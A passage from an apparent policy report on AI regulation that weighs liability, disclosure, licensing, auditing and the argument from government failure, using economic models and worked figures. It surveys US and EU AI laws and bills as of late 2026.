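
### Remedies and what they cost

A statute could specify when the government may block a model and what it must prove. Anthropic asked for such a process in its June statement. Developers could then plan around the law instead of presidential decisions that can change from one conversation to the next. But Congress is slow to correct mistakes, and a statute would restrain officials only if it also limited the older powers they could use in its place. For example, an AI law that left export controls unchanged would not have prevented the letter of 12 June.

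Voluntary agreements are faster but commit nobody. In September, Trump and the heads of the largest AI companies signed safety standards described as "morally binding" (CBS News, *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*, 2026). Wheeler's *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026) objects that the standards leave companies free to define their own oversight. The government also remains free to change its mind.

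An independent agency would separate the regulator from the military customer. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, rejects a regulator under White House control for related reasons and prefers independent standards and audits, while Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to create a new expert agency. Distance from the president would make promises more believable, but it would also make it harder to use the NSA's knowledge quickly, and the agency would still face pressure from industry. Its independence would depend on how far the courts let Congress limit the president's power to dismiss its leaders.

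A law could let officials suspend a model immediately, without a judge's approval, but require them to justify the suspension to a judge within five days. Under such a law, officials could still have acted on the evening of 12 June, and if their evidence was poor, customers might have lost access for five days instead of 19. But judges know little about hacking and may defer to officials who cite national security, as courts often have.

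Officials could also publish their reasons. Publishing exactly how someone defeated a model's safeguards would help attackers, but the government could publish the standard it applied and the general result, and show the technique only to the judge and the company. This would make it easier to see whether the government had treated two developers equally.

None of these measures does much about the state's own use of AI. The Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* proposes that Congress designate high-risk areas in which the executive could not use AI without congressional approval. A vote would be too slow for a decision during a war, so Congress would have to decide much earlier which military uses to allow, when it knew less about what the models could do.

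## The argument from government failure against regulating AI

Critics of AI regulation often combine capture, ignorance and bad incentives into one argument. Few of them state every step, but at its strongest it runs like this:

1. AI markets sometimes fail, but competition, reputation and the courts correct much of the damage.
2. A regulator would be prone to capture, would know too little and would respond to bad incentives.
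3. Its rules would therefore cost more than the harm they prevented.
4. Bad rules last for decades, whereas companies and customers correct market errors fairly quickly.
5. Governments should therefore not create a dedicated AI regulator, or should at least wait until they know more.

The argument avoids the nirvana fallacy if it compares a real regulator with a real market. But whether its steps hold depends on the facts and may differ from one kind of harm to another.

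### Who makes the argument, and which rules they accept

Dean Ball gives a detailed version of this argument in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. He objects to a central regulator with authority over AI in general because he thinks the professions and industries that AI threatens could capture it as easily as AI companies could. One victory there might slow AI in every field, so he calls the agency a potential "legal chokepoint". For example, a section of a Nevada bill would have required a licensed human to review AI output that competes with licensed professionals' work. Choosing between consumers and professions is a political decision, and Ball wants legislatures to make it openly rather than leave it to an agency that claims to be purely technical.

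Ball still accepts a good deal of regulation. If AI agents committed 10,000 frauds in a day, he writes, the police would have to pursue each case while the developer might owe nothing, and he calls it unjust to leave the whole cost to taxpayers. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Dean Ball on how AI is a huge deal* (2025), he said that democratic government is "sort of meant to be reactive", but he also mocked relying on legal liability when a terrorist causes a pandemic ("I look forward to suing them") and said that AI companies must prevent some harms themselves. In 2024 he and Daniel Kokotajlo had called for transparency rules and whistleblower protections.

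James Broughel, in *Rules for Robots* (2023), proposes a four-step test in which officials show that a problem exists, define the outcome they want, list the alternatives (including doing nothing) and rank them. The problem must be substantial and usually systemic, so a few bad examples aren't enough. Broughel accepts regulation where current law is inadequate and the market failure is large. He expects licensing to shut out small firms and open-source projects, which he would count as a government failure.

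He accepts that bans or strict licensing can make sense for threats to human survival, but his default is "resilience", which means relying on markets and the wealth they create to cope with dangers as they appear. He supports this with a table of eight scenarios for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that at least matches people across a wide range of tasks. In the table, resilience is better in four scenarios, prevention is clearly better in none, and either could be better in the rest. But of the four scenarios that favor resilience, two are ones where AGI is harmless or impossible, and two are ones where no policy can achieve the desired outcome. In every scenario where the danger is real and a remedy is feasible, either approach could be better, so the table gives no reason to presume against prevention in those cases.

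Adam Thierer's book *Permissionless Innovation* (2014) gave its name to the view that people should be free to try new technologies unless there is a compelling case that these will cause serious harm. Thierer accepts precaution when a harm is highly probable, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic. The American law professor Gregory Dickinson builds on his work in *Law Proofing the Future*. Printing presses, comic books and lifts all caused alarm and led to special laws, many of which aged badly. Dickinson would let courts extend the general law on fraud, negligence and contracts to AI, one case at a time. He wants new legislation to be "rare, modest, and general".

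Stout (2026), in *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, opposes broad supervision of AI systems but supports clear, enforceable rules against specific misuses. He also thinks identity checks are worth considering for people who use the most sensitive capabilities. All five writers accept some rules for AI and object mostly to broad agencies and to requiring permission in advance.

### What competition, reputation and courts can correct

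Existing law already covers many harms from AI. Dickinson's example is "dark patterns", which are designs that trick people into buying or agreeing to something. A website that shows a countdown for a sale that never ends breaks American consumer law whether a person or a model designed the page. A new statute against the same trick would mostly add compliance costs. Broughel observes that companies also have strong reasons to fix problems that threaten their finances or reputation, and often do so faster than officials would. This is plausible for a chatbot that quotes the wrong prices, because customers notice and can go elsewhere.

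Courts work less well when the harm is larger than the company. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this in 1986 as the "judgment-proof problem". A company that owns assets worth A and causes harm H loses only the smaller of the two, because it goes bankrupt. If a safeguard lowers the probability of the harm by Δp, the company gains

Δp × min(H, A)

while society gains Δp × H. Suppose a developer with $5bn in assets could spend $100m to cut the chance of a $50bn disaster from 2% to 1%. The safeguard is worth $500m to society but only $50m to the developer, which will not buy it. Although the largest developers are worth far more than $5bn, some harms could exceed what even they own. In 2020 the economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers put the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at about $16 trillion.

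Customers can't punish a company for a product it hasn't sold. MacCarthy and Beier (2026) point out in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* that the models behind that summer's cyberattacks were still in research or testing. The victims included Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and government websites in Australia and the United States. According to a report they cite, AI companies were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. Many of these may be trivial, but the number makes it harder to dismiss the problem as a few anecdotes, which was Broughel's concern in 2023.

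Companies also have less to fear for their reputations when outsiders don't hear about their failures. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* says that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages, and has not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about the June breach of an Australian health portal. LawAI thinks uncertainty about what the law requires may partly explain this. Whatever the reason, a disclosure rule would make reputation a more effective check on companies.

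### How likely a regulator is to fail

Dickinson's main example of capture is California's privacy law of 2018. A property developer had financed a ballot initiative for strict privacy rules. Legislators could not have amended the initiative once voters approved it, so they rushed through a statute to prevent the vote. They relied partly on wording from lobbyists, and compliance was expected to burden small companies most. But Dickinson says that the law meaningfully expanded people's rights. If its benefits exceeded its costs, this was at most what Carpenter and Moss call weak capture, which is a reason to improve a law rather than do without one.

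Ball's point about the professions is a better argument for a narrow agency than for no agency. An agency that could act only against risks of mass harm could not require a lawyer to check a chatbot's advice. Lawyers and doctors also dominate many of the state boards that license their professions, so leaving AI to existing regulators could give those professions more influence over it. Ball might reply that a narrow mandate tends to grow, and legislators would have to write its limits into the statute. On expertise, he concedes in a footnote that by most accounts the British and American AI safety institutes hired able staff.

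The American economist Donald Wittman challenged the idea that democratic governments fail systematically. In *Why Democracies Produce Efficient Results* (1989), he argued that theories of government failure assume that voters are very foolish, that politicians face little competition, or that political bargains are very hard to reach. Voters don't need to study every bill, because opponents have a reason to expose bad policies, parties have reputations to protect, and people can discount what a candidate says on behalf of his donors. Voters' ignorance also does less damage if their mistakes cancel out. If 900 of 1,000 voters know nothing and split evenly between two candidates, while the other 100 all choose the better one, the better candidate wins by 550 votes to 450.

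However, if 56% of the uninformed voters lean towards the worse candidate, he wins by 504 to 496. Bryan Caplan argued in *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007) that voters' mistakes about economics do lean in particular directions. Wittman's theory is also of limited use to supporters of AI regulation. If democratic politics is generally efficient, Congress's failure to pass a comprehensive AI law is probably efficient too. Wittman does show that a critic has to explain why competition between politicians would not correct a bad AI agency.

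In *The Economic Role of the State* (1989), the economist Joseph Stiglitz listed advantages that governments have over private groups. They can tax, forbid and punish, and they have lower transaction costs because they don't need to persuade every member to join. If ten developers would all be safer with a testing standard but each would save money by ignoring it, a voluntary agreement may collapse. A law can bind all ten and any company that enters the market later. Stiglitz acknowledged that the same powers make a government's mistakes harder to escape. His reasoning supports government action where an agreement needs everyone to take part, but it gives no reason for officials to choose the design of a chatbot.

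### The record of past regulation

*Market failure?*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, the free-market think tank where Broughel worked, says that government failures are often worse than the market failures the government was trying to fix. Its examples include sugar tariffs, rent control and California's high-speed railway. Examples can't show how common such failures are, so a survey of many policies is more useful.

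Clifford Winston's *Government Failure versus Market Failure* (2006) reviews studies of American policies on market power, poor information, externalities and public goods. Winston found few major cases in which the government had corrected a market failure efficiently, and concluded that government failure may cost the country considerably more than market failure. This is serious evidence for the argument against regulating AI, because much of it comes from measurements made after policies took effect.

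Winston's definition of failure, though, includes policies that did more good than harm if another policy would have done better. A clean-air rule with a net benefit of $10bn would count as a failure if a pollution tax could have had a net benefit of $15bn. That would be a reason to replace the rule with the tax, but not to repeal it without a replacement.

The removal of lead from American petrol is one of the best-measured successes. In 1985 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) cut the limit from 1.1 grams per gallon of leaded petrol to 0.1 grams, effective from the start of 1986. It estimated that the rule would cost refiners about $0.6bn in 1986 and bring benefits of about $7.8bn. Most of the benefits came from lower blood pressure in adults, the least certain part of the estimate. Leaving out blood pressure, the benefits were still about $1.9bn, three times the cost. The average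 lead level in Americans' blood fell by 78% between the late 1970s and about 1990, although manufacturers also stopped using lead solder in food cans in that period.

Lead was an easier problem than AI because inspectors could measure it in fuel, doctors could measure it in blood, and refiners already knew how to make petrol without it. No instrument measures how much a model adds to the risk of a pandemic. Comparing lead with airlines is still useful, because the Civil Aeronautics Board limited competition in an industry that could have been competitive, whereas the EPA reduced harm to third parties. A licensing system that let officials decide how many AI developers a country needs would resemble the airline board. A rule requiring developers to stop their models from helping strangers break into computers would be closer to the lead rule, but only if officials could tell whether developers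 had complied.

### Rules that last and harms that last

Gordon Tullock explained in 1975 why bad rules are hard to remove. Suppose a city limits the number of taxis, which earns the owner of each taxi licence an extra $20,000 a year. If investors want a 10% return, the licence sells for $200,000. A driver who buys one at that price makes only a normal return, because the original owner took the gain. Abolishing the limit would help passengers but cost the driver $200,000, so he will fight to keep it. Tullock called this the transitional gains trap. Shareholders of an AI company could be in the same position if they had paid a high price for their shares because a licensing rule kept out competitors.

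Yet legislators have repealed even well-protected rules, though this can take decades. Steven Morrison and Clifford Winston estimated in 1986 that ending controls on airline fares and routes was worth about $6bn a year to travellers, in 1977 dollars. Congress loosened its control of road haulage in 1980, and in 1995 it abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission, which dated from 1887.

Governments have so far changed AI rules much faster. President Biden's executive order lasted less than 15 months. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* notes that Colorado rewrote its 2024 AI law in 2026. The export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos lasted less than three weeks. After they were lifted, The Economist's *America should not imprison frontier AI* predicted that America was unlikely to stop licensing AI releases now that it had started. Officials still have the powers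 they used in June. All these measures were new and none had created an established group of licence holders, so a ten-year-old agency could be much harder to close.

Market errors can last too. A company can correct a chatbot's bad advice in an afternoon, but nobody can take back stolen medical records or bring back people killed in a pandemic. The claim that markets correct themselves faster than governments therefore holds for many AI products but not for the harms that most worry supporters of regulation. A mistaken safety rule may also cause irreversible harm. Broughel warns that a ban could hold back careful developers and let criminals or hostile states get ahead.

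### Capture can also prevent regulation

A company that can influence the wording of a rule may also be able to stop the rule from passing. Leaded petrol is an example. After workers who made the additive died in the 1920s, the US Surgeon General appointed a committee, which in 1926 found no good grounds for banning leaded petrol and called for more research. Scientists funded by the lead industry did much of that research over the next four decades, and the EPA began to limit lead in petrol only in the 1970s. Part of the delay came from real ignorance about the effects of small doses, but the industry had considerable control over what officials could learn.

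Ramzanali and Lenhart describe a similar delay in technology policy as "regulatory debt". Programmers take on "technical debt" when they write hasty code to meet a deadline, and each later change then takes more work. Ramzanali and Lenhart argue that Congress likewise never dealt with problems in web search, social media, cloud computing and data brokerage, all of which AI now depends on, and that officials keep stretching laws written for other industries. The comparison explains how delay can make later regulation harder, but it doesn't prove that every missing law is a government failure.

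The lack of a dedicated law also did not prevent the restrictions of June 2026. Ball wrote in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that the voluntary testing programme had become involuntary licensing in practice, and that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get a licence. This system is worse than many he had criticised a year earlier, and it arose without the central regulator he had warned against.

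### Courts, copyright and preemption are government action

Courts are also part of the government, so choosing them over regulators still means relying on government. Judges may know as little about AI as officials do, and they see only the cases that someone brings. They have the advantage of ruling on a real dispute after hearing both sides. But under a general duty of "reasonable care", a developer has to guess what a judge will require years later, whereas with a specific rule it knows the requirement in advance.

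Old laws can also restrict AI more than a new one would. *UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety* (Breese, October 2026) reported that Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said copyright law already makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model in the country. He gave this as one reason not to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". If he is right, a general property law already restricts AI in the way critics fear an AI agency would, without anyone having weighed the risks and benefits of frontier models. Parliament would have to act to loosen that restriction.

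Federal preemption, which stops states from enforcing their own laws, is another example. Kevin Frazier and Thierer counted about 1,000 AI bills in American legislatures in the first four months of 2025 and urged Congress to override the states. According to the Hoover Institution, President Trump issued an order in December 2025 that sought to preempt state AI laws, and in March 2026 his administration asked Congress for a uniform national standard. Preemption might save companies a lot of money, since a national business may otherwise have to follow the strictest state's rules. But lobbyists can capture a preemption bill just as they can a licensing bill. Hayek's argument about scattered knowledge also counts against preemption, because 50 states trying different rules may discover something that Congress would not. Anyone who argues from government failure should therefore apply the same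 test to preemption as to a new agency.

### Whether to act early or wait

When a technology is new, governments can still change its course but don't know what it will do, so waiting seems sensible. By the time they know, people depend on the technology and it is hard to change. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) calls this the Collingridge dilemma, after a 1980 book by David Collingridge. But Ball told 80,000 Hours that "regulation invites path dependency", meaning that an early rule can fix the direction of later ones. Restrictions on open-source AI, for example, might remove a future check on the power of the largest AI companies.

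Slow government is a reason for caution, because a mistaken rule may last, but it also makes waiting more dangerous. A simple model shows both effects. Suppose that a type of AI is dangerous with probability p, and that if so, a rule prevents harm worth H a year. The rule costs C a year whether or not the danger is real. A government that waits to learn the truth takes m years to adopt a rule that turns out to be necessary. A government that acts now takes n years to repeal a rule that turns out to be unnecessary. Acting now is better when

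p(H − C)m > (1 − p)Cn

If p is 20%, H is $1bn and C is $50m, each year of delay in adopting a necessary rule adds $190m to the expected cost of waiting, and each year of delay in repealing an unnecessary one adds $40m to the expected cost of acting.

| Years to adopt a necessary rule | Years to repeal an unnecessary rule | Expected cost of waiting | Expected cost of acting now | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
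| 1 | 1 | $190m | $40m | Act now |
| 1 | 10 | $190m | $400m | Wait |
| 3 | 10 | $570m | $400m | Act now |

The critics are right that a government should wait if it adopts necessary rules quickly and repeals bad ones slowly, but a government that is slow at both may do better to start early. An expiry date helps by limiting how long an unnecessary rule can last, although companies that the rule protects may lobby to renew it.

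The model assumes that an early rule works as well as a later one, which Dickinson and Ball would both doubt. If ignorance halves the harm that the early rule prevents, each year's delay in adopting it costs only about $90m, and waiting becomes the better choice in the last row as well. The probabilities are also guesses. At p = 5%, with the original figures, a year's delay costs $47.5m whether it is in adopting the rule or in repealing it. At lower probabilities, delay in repeal costs more.

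### How much of the argument survives

The argument succeeds against many proposals. When a harm is small and easy to notice, and the company responsible can pay for it, a special AI rule may repeat the general law and give lobbyists another rule to influence. The evidence on capture and persistence also weighs heavily against a broad agency with power over every use of AI, or a licence that limits the number of developers.

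The argument from government failure does not support a general rule against regulating AI. Markets and courts cannot reliably correct an error when the harm exceeds the company's assets or becomes known only after the damage is permanent. A regulator might still make matters worse, depending on its powers, what it can measure and how easily legislators can correct it. The argument is therefore mainly about what form regulation should take. It can be a reason to have no new rule on a particular harm, but only when every feasible design would do worse than existing law.

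## How liability, disclosure, licensing and audits compare

A government with enough power to stop companies from harming people can also use that power to harm people. Forms of regulation balance these two dangers differently, so the best one depends partly on the government that will run it.

### From private agreements to state ownership

In *The New Comparative Economics* (2003), Djankov, Glaeser and colleagues compare institutions by how they balance harm by private parties against harm by the state. They call private harm "disorder", which includes fraud, accidents and monopoly prices. They call state harm "dictatorship", even when an agency merely helps established firms keep out new ones.

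For example, a company that sells shares may lie about its finances. Society can rely on the company's wish to protect its reputation, let cheated investors sue, have an agency inspect the company's books, or have the state take over the sale of shares. Each option gives officials more power than the one before, which should reduce disorder and increase dictatorship. A country should stop when the next step would add more harm from the state than it would remove from disorder.

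Suppose companies do $60m of harm a year when only courts restrain them and $25m under a regulator, while the regulator raises harm by the state from $10m to $25m. Total harm falls from $70m to $50m, so the regulator is worth having. If the regulator were corrupt and harm by the state reached $60m, the total would be $85m, and courts alone would be better. According to Djankov and colleagues, an effective government, open records and a free press all reduce the harm from giving officials more power. They conclude that a society needs regulation only where reputation and courts can't control disorder, and that the case for it is strongest when one side of a transaction is much more powerful than the other.

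Countries can also combine the steps. A legislature can write specific safety rules and let injured people enforce them in court, where proving that a company broke a written rule is easier than proving negligence. Some measures make both problems worse. Price controls, for example, encourage officials to play favourites and customers to pay bribes.

### When a company can defeat a lawsuit

Before 1900, Americans relied mainly on private lawsuits to restrain business. Edward Glaeser and Andrei Shleifer asked in 2003 why the country then created so many regulators, most of them between 1887 and 1917. Their answer, as Djankov and colleagues summarise it, was that railways and other large firms injured passengers and workers and had the money to overwhelm anyone who sued. The firms hired better lawyers, and some bribed judges and legislators.

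Glaeser and Shleifer's model shows why a regulator may be harder to defeat than a court. Courts award damages only after an accident, and accidents are rare, so the damages have to be large to make a company careful. But large damages also give the company a reason to spend heavily to avoid paying them.

Suppose a company has a 1% chance of causing an accident for which it would owe $10bn, but could defeat the claim by spending $500m on lawyers, delay and political help. Its expected cost from the accident is then only $5m, so it won't pay $20m for a safeguard that prevents it. Now suppose an inspector fines the company $50m if the safeguard is missing, whether or not anyone has been hurt. If defeating the inspector would also cost $500m, the company will buy the safeguard. If $10m in favours would win him over, regulation fails too. Glaeser and Shleifer think a country where the law is that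 weak may do best to leave companies alone.

Frontier developers have large legal budgets, so the argument applies to them, but they can also spend that money on lobbying. Djankov and colleagues accept Stigler's point that the new American agencies brought more capture, but still judge that the country was better off than in 1880.

### Shavell's four conditions

Lawsuits can also fail to make a company careful for reasons unrelated to the company's influence over judges. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) identifies four conditions that determine whether liability or regulation works better.

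The first is who knows more about the risk. A developer usually knows more about its model than any official does. This favours liability, because the threat of damages gives the developer a reason to use what it knows. The advantage is smaller for dangers that appear only across several companies. An official who reads incident reports from five developers may notice a pattern that no single developer could see.

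The second is whether the company could pay for the harm. The judgment-proof problem makes liability weak against catastrophes. Compulsory insurance would make more money available, as it does for American nuclear power stations, but insurers have few past AI disasters to base their prices on.

The third is whether anyone would sue. A person who loses his savings to a cloned voice may never learn which company's model produced it. If q is the probability that victims sue and win, H is the harm and A is the company's assets, the share of the harm that the company expects to pay is

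q × min(H, A) / H

If a company with $5bn in assets causes $50bn of harm and faces a one in five chance of a successful lawsuit, its expected payment is $1bn, or 2% of the harm.

The last condition is administrative cost. Courts spend nothing on a company that harms nobody, while a regulator has to inspect careful and careless companies alike. Courts are therefore a cheaper way to regulate the thousands of businesses that build products on other companies' models. But inspecting a handful of frontier developers would cost little compared with the harm they could cause.

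Together, the conditions favour liability for most AI products and regulation for rare disasters. Shavell thought existing law roughly followed this pattern, with lawsuits controlling everyday accidents and regulators major hazards to health and the environment.

Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, found that neither liability nor regulation is always better and that using both is generally best. For example, suppose two developers can each lower the chance that their model causes an accident. Each percentage point of reduction is worth $4m to society at developer A and $10m at developer B, whose accidents would be worse. Lowering the chance by *a* points costs either developer *a*²/2 million dollars, so the ideal reduction is 4 points at A and 10 at B.

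A has few assets and expects to pay for only 25% of any harm it causes, so lawsuits alone lead it to stop at 1 point. B expects to pay for 80% and stops at 8 points. A regulator who can't tell which model is more dangerous has to set one standard for both, and the best single standard is 7 points.

| | Reduction at A | Reduction at B | Net gain to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability alone | 1 point | 8 points | $51.5m |
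| One standard of 7 points | 7 points | 7 points | $49m |
| Liability and a standard of 4 points | 4 points | 8 points | $56m |
| Ideal | 4 points | 10 points | $58m |

With liability in place, the regulator can set a lower standard. That standard makes A more careful without wasting its money, and the threat of lawsuits makes B do more than the standard requires. This works only if B can still lose a lawsuit after meeting the standard. If compliance protected B from lawsuits, B would also stop at 4 points, and the gain would fall to $40m, which is less than either tool achieves alone.

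### Four tools and what they require

Proposals for regulating AI mostly use disclosure, registration, licensing or auditing. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) examines whether companies are technically able to comply with each one and whether the government could enforce it.

Guha and colleagues also ask whether a rule fits the harm. In 2023 MIT students spent an hour asking chatbots how to cause a pandemic, and the chatbots suggested four pathogens and ways to make them. Guha and colleagues found substantially similar pointers on Wikipedia. They suggested that controls on laboratories and suppliers of raw materials might do more good than controls on language models. Their comparison used a 2023 chatbot, so it is weak evidence of what models can add today. But controls on materials would also stop someone who learned the method from a textbook.

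| Tool | What the state must know | Officials' discretion | How industry could capture it | How it could become empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Which facts matter, and whether they are true | Little | By writing the template | Vague promises |
| Registration | Which models to list | Little, unless officials can refuse an entry | By narrowing the definitions | A list nobody uses |
| Licensing | How safe a model is before release, and how safe it should be | A great deal | By adding conditions that newcomers can't meet | Automatic approval |
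| Auditing | Which tests reveal danger, and who can run them | Some, shared with auditors | By choosing lenient auditors | Checklists |

Disclosure gives officials the least power, but an agency still needs technical staff to decide which information is useful and to check it. Some information may be impossible to supply. For example, a duty to label AI-written text could depend on watermarks (hidden signals in the text), and Guha and colleagues report that experts disagree about whether watermarks are reliable.

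Evidence that disclosure changes behaviour is also weaker than it once looked. In 1998 Los Angeles began making restaurants display hygiene grades. Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie estimated in 2003 that the grades had cut hospital admissions for food poisoning by 20%. In 2019 Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader found that the largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had hit the south of the state shortly before the grading began. Admissions then fell just as much in nearby counties that had not changed their grading. Diners can understand a letter grade, but few customers can judge an AI developer's safety report, so its value depends on journalists, researchers and officials who read it for them.

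Through registration, officials learn who is building which models and whom to call in an emergency. Guha and colleagues warn that the criteria for registering may not match risk, a weakness that compute thresholds share. An agency could also receive too many entries while the developers it most wanted to find did not register. Registration can turn into licensing if using an unregistered model is illegal and officials can delay an entry, because they then decide what reaches the market.

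A licensing agency has to set a safety standard for a general-purpose model without knowing whether customers will use it to write letters or to run a power station. Stanford HAI's *AI Regulatory Alignment* (2023), a policy brief on the same research, estimates that setting up the agency and its standards would take months or years. The brief adds that licensing could concentrate the market and impede safety research. A university group that modifies models to study their faults might need a licence it couldn't afford. An agency can also refuse good models or approve bad ones, for the reasons the drug cases illustrate. But licensing is the only one of the four that stops a dangerous release by default, whereas the others depend on somebody noticing the danger and acting.

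Guha and colleagues describe auditing as effective but expensive, and doubt that experts can easily agree on uniform criteria. Without them, an auditor may be able to confirm only that a developer followed its own policy, however weak.

### Do compliance costs protect incumbents?

Any of these tools can impose the kind of fixed cost the moat hypothesis relies on. Carvão and colleagues list entrenching incumbents among the dangers of badly designed regulation. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a privacy law that took effect in May 2018, is one of the few cases where economists have measured this effect.

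Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied more than 27,000 leading websites and the outside companies that supplied them with services such as advertising and visitor statistics. A week after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect in May 2018, websites were using 15% fewer of these suppliers for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, so concentration among suppliers rose by 17%, and the shares of Google and Facebook grew. The drop in supplier use and the rise in concentration had both faded by the end of the year, except in advertising, the category regulators watched most closely.

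The effect on apps looks larger. Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel examined 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. They found that the law led about a third of available apps to leave and halved the number of new ones. They estimated that, in the long run, consumers would lose about a third of the benefit they got from apps. This doesn't count what people gained in privacy, but the loss is still large, partly because nobody can tell in advance which new app will become popular.

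These results don't transfer directly to a law that covers only the largest AI developers. The GDPR applies to a two-person app company as well as to Google, while SB 53's main duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500m. Such a law could still affect small companies indirectly. Some of the websites probably kept Google because a large supplier seemed legally safer. In the same way, a hospital might insist on a model that comes with an official safety report, even though no law requires small developers to produce one.

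A revenue threshold can also discourage growth. Suppose crossing it costs a developer $20m a year, and the developer earns 10 cents of profit on each extra dollar of revenue. A developer with revenue of $490m would have to grow past about $690m to be better off than if it had not grown.

The GDPR is a closer precedent for the EU AI Act's rules on "high-risk" uses. These uses include screening job applicants, and many small companies sell software that does this.

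### The laws and bills on this scale

| Law or bill | Main tools | Status on 5 December 2026 | Failure it risks most |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | Disclosure, incident reports | In force since January 2026 | Vague promises |
| RAISE Act, New York | Disclosure, incident reports | Takes effect in January 2027 | Vague promises |
| EU AI Act | Required safeguards, testing, fines | Partly in force, with some duties postponed | Delay, and standards that industry shapes |
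| FRONTIER Act | Disclosure, outside evaluation | Bill in Congress | Evaluation without a standard |
| MONITOR Act | Licensing | Bill in Congress | Wrong or political decisions on release |
| SAFE AI Act | Government testing, safety standards, liability | Discussion draft | Late standards and early discretion |

Ramzanali and Lenhart group the California and New York laws together because both require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents to state officials. Under SB 53, California's attorney general can seek up to $1m for each violation, including a developer's failure to follow its own framework. The penalty makes the published promises more credible but also gives developers a reason to promise less. The $1m maximum is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company with these duties.

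New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and amendments in March 2026 brought it close to California's law. The New York law gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California usually allows 15 days, and it creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. The amendments dropped a ban, included in the version legislators first passed, on releasing any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The ban would have been the strongest part of the law and the hardest to apply, because officials would have had to decide which risks were unreasonable.

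The EU's AI Act gives the state more power. Prabhakar and colleagues explain that the provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks and the quality of its data, document the system, provide for human oversight and monitor the system after sale. The Act's bans on certain practices applied from February 2025, and its duties for general-purpose models from August 2025. The high-risk duties were due to apply in August 2026 to stand-alone systems and in August 2027 to AI inside products such as medical devices, but a regulation adopted in 2026 postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028 respectively.

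The delay had a practical reason, because companies were waiting for technical standards that European standards bodies had not finished, but industry had also lobbied for more time. Companies also influence the standards. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, found in 2025 that more than half of the main standards committee's 143 members worked for companies or consultancies. Many of these members are there because they know how the systems work, but a standard that suits their employers could weaken a strict law without any vote in Parliament.

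*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main US federal proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, and none would override stronger state laws. Putting the regulator in Commerce carries a risk, because the department also promotes American exports and imposed the controls on Anthropic in June. Any proposal that hasn't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will have to start again in the next one.

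The FRONTIER Act has changed the most. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the original July bill, a bipartisan proposal to replace differing state rules with uniform national ones. Developers' duties under that bill, including audits and incident reports, varied with their size. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has since revised it to leave stronger state laws in place. Jay Obernolte, her Republican partner on the original, is still in talks with her but is not a formal sponsor of the new version.

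The revised FRONTIER Act relies on independent organisations to evaluate models but sets no binding federal safety standards. An evaluator could therefore find a serious weakness without being able to say that the developer had broken a rule, and officials would have to decide for themselves what was dangerous enough to block. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) had joined Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other groups in a letter asking senators for mandatory government standards. They argued that transparency "will continue to fall short" without them. The revised bill would not meet that demand, but it has the advantage that officials couldn't lock a bad standard into law.

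Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model, with independent organisations doing the testing. Hashim and colleagues write that this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. A statute might make those decisions more predictable, but every release would depend on officials who face the same pressures that distort drug approval and whose department has an interest in selling American AI abroad.

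The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. Its sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, published an outline on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026) and a discussion draft about two weeks later. The Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before release or internal use. It would also require models to meet government safety standards and make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

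The bill therefore combines liability and regulation, as Shavell recommended. The liability rule could help victims who can't prove negligence, though it wouldn't help those who never learn which model harmed them. The resident evaluators would see far more than an agency that reads reports. They could also come to share the developers' outlook, the danger Kwak described in bank examiners. Moving them between companies every year or two would reduce this risk, but some expertise would be lost.

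The draft also lets CAISI, the government's testing body, require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow or on the inputs to development. CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Limits on inputs such as computing power would be fairly easy to check, but a limit on capabilities would need a better measure than METR had at Anthropic, where reasonable methods gave very different results.

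Most of the bill's measures would start 18 months after it passed, so if Congress passed it in June 2027, they would begin in December 2028. Hashim and colleagues call this delay the bill's biggest problem. The Commerce Secretary, however, could issue emergency halting orders almost at once, and for those 18 months would do so without the safety standards meant to guide them. A developer that received such an order could be as unsure of what it had to fix as Anthropic was in June 2026. Congress could reduce this danger by writing a temporary standard into the bill, such as requiring that a model have caused or nearly caused serious harm, and by letting each order lapse after a few weeks unless a court renewed it.

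## Private auditors and industry self-regulation

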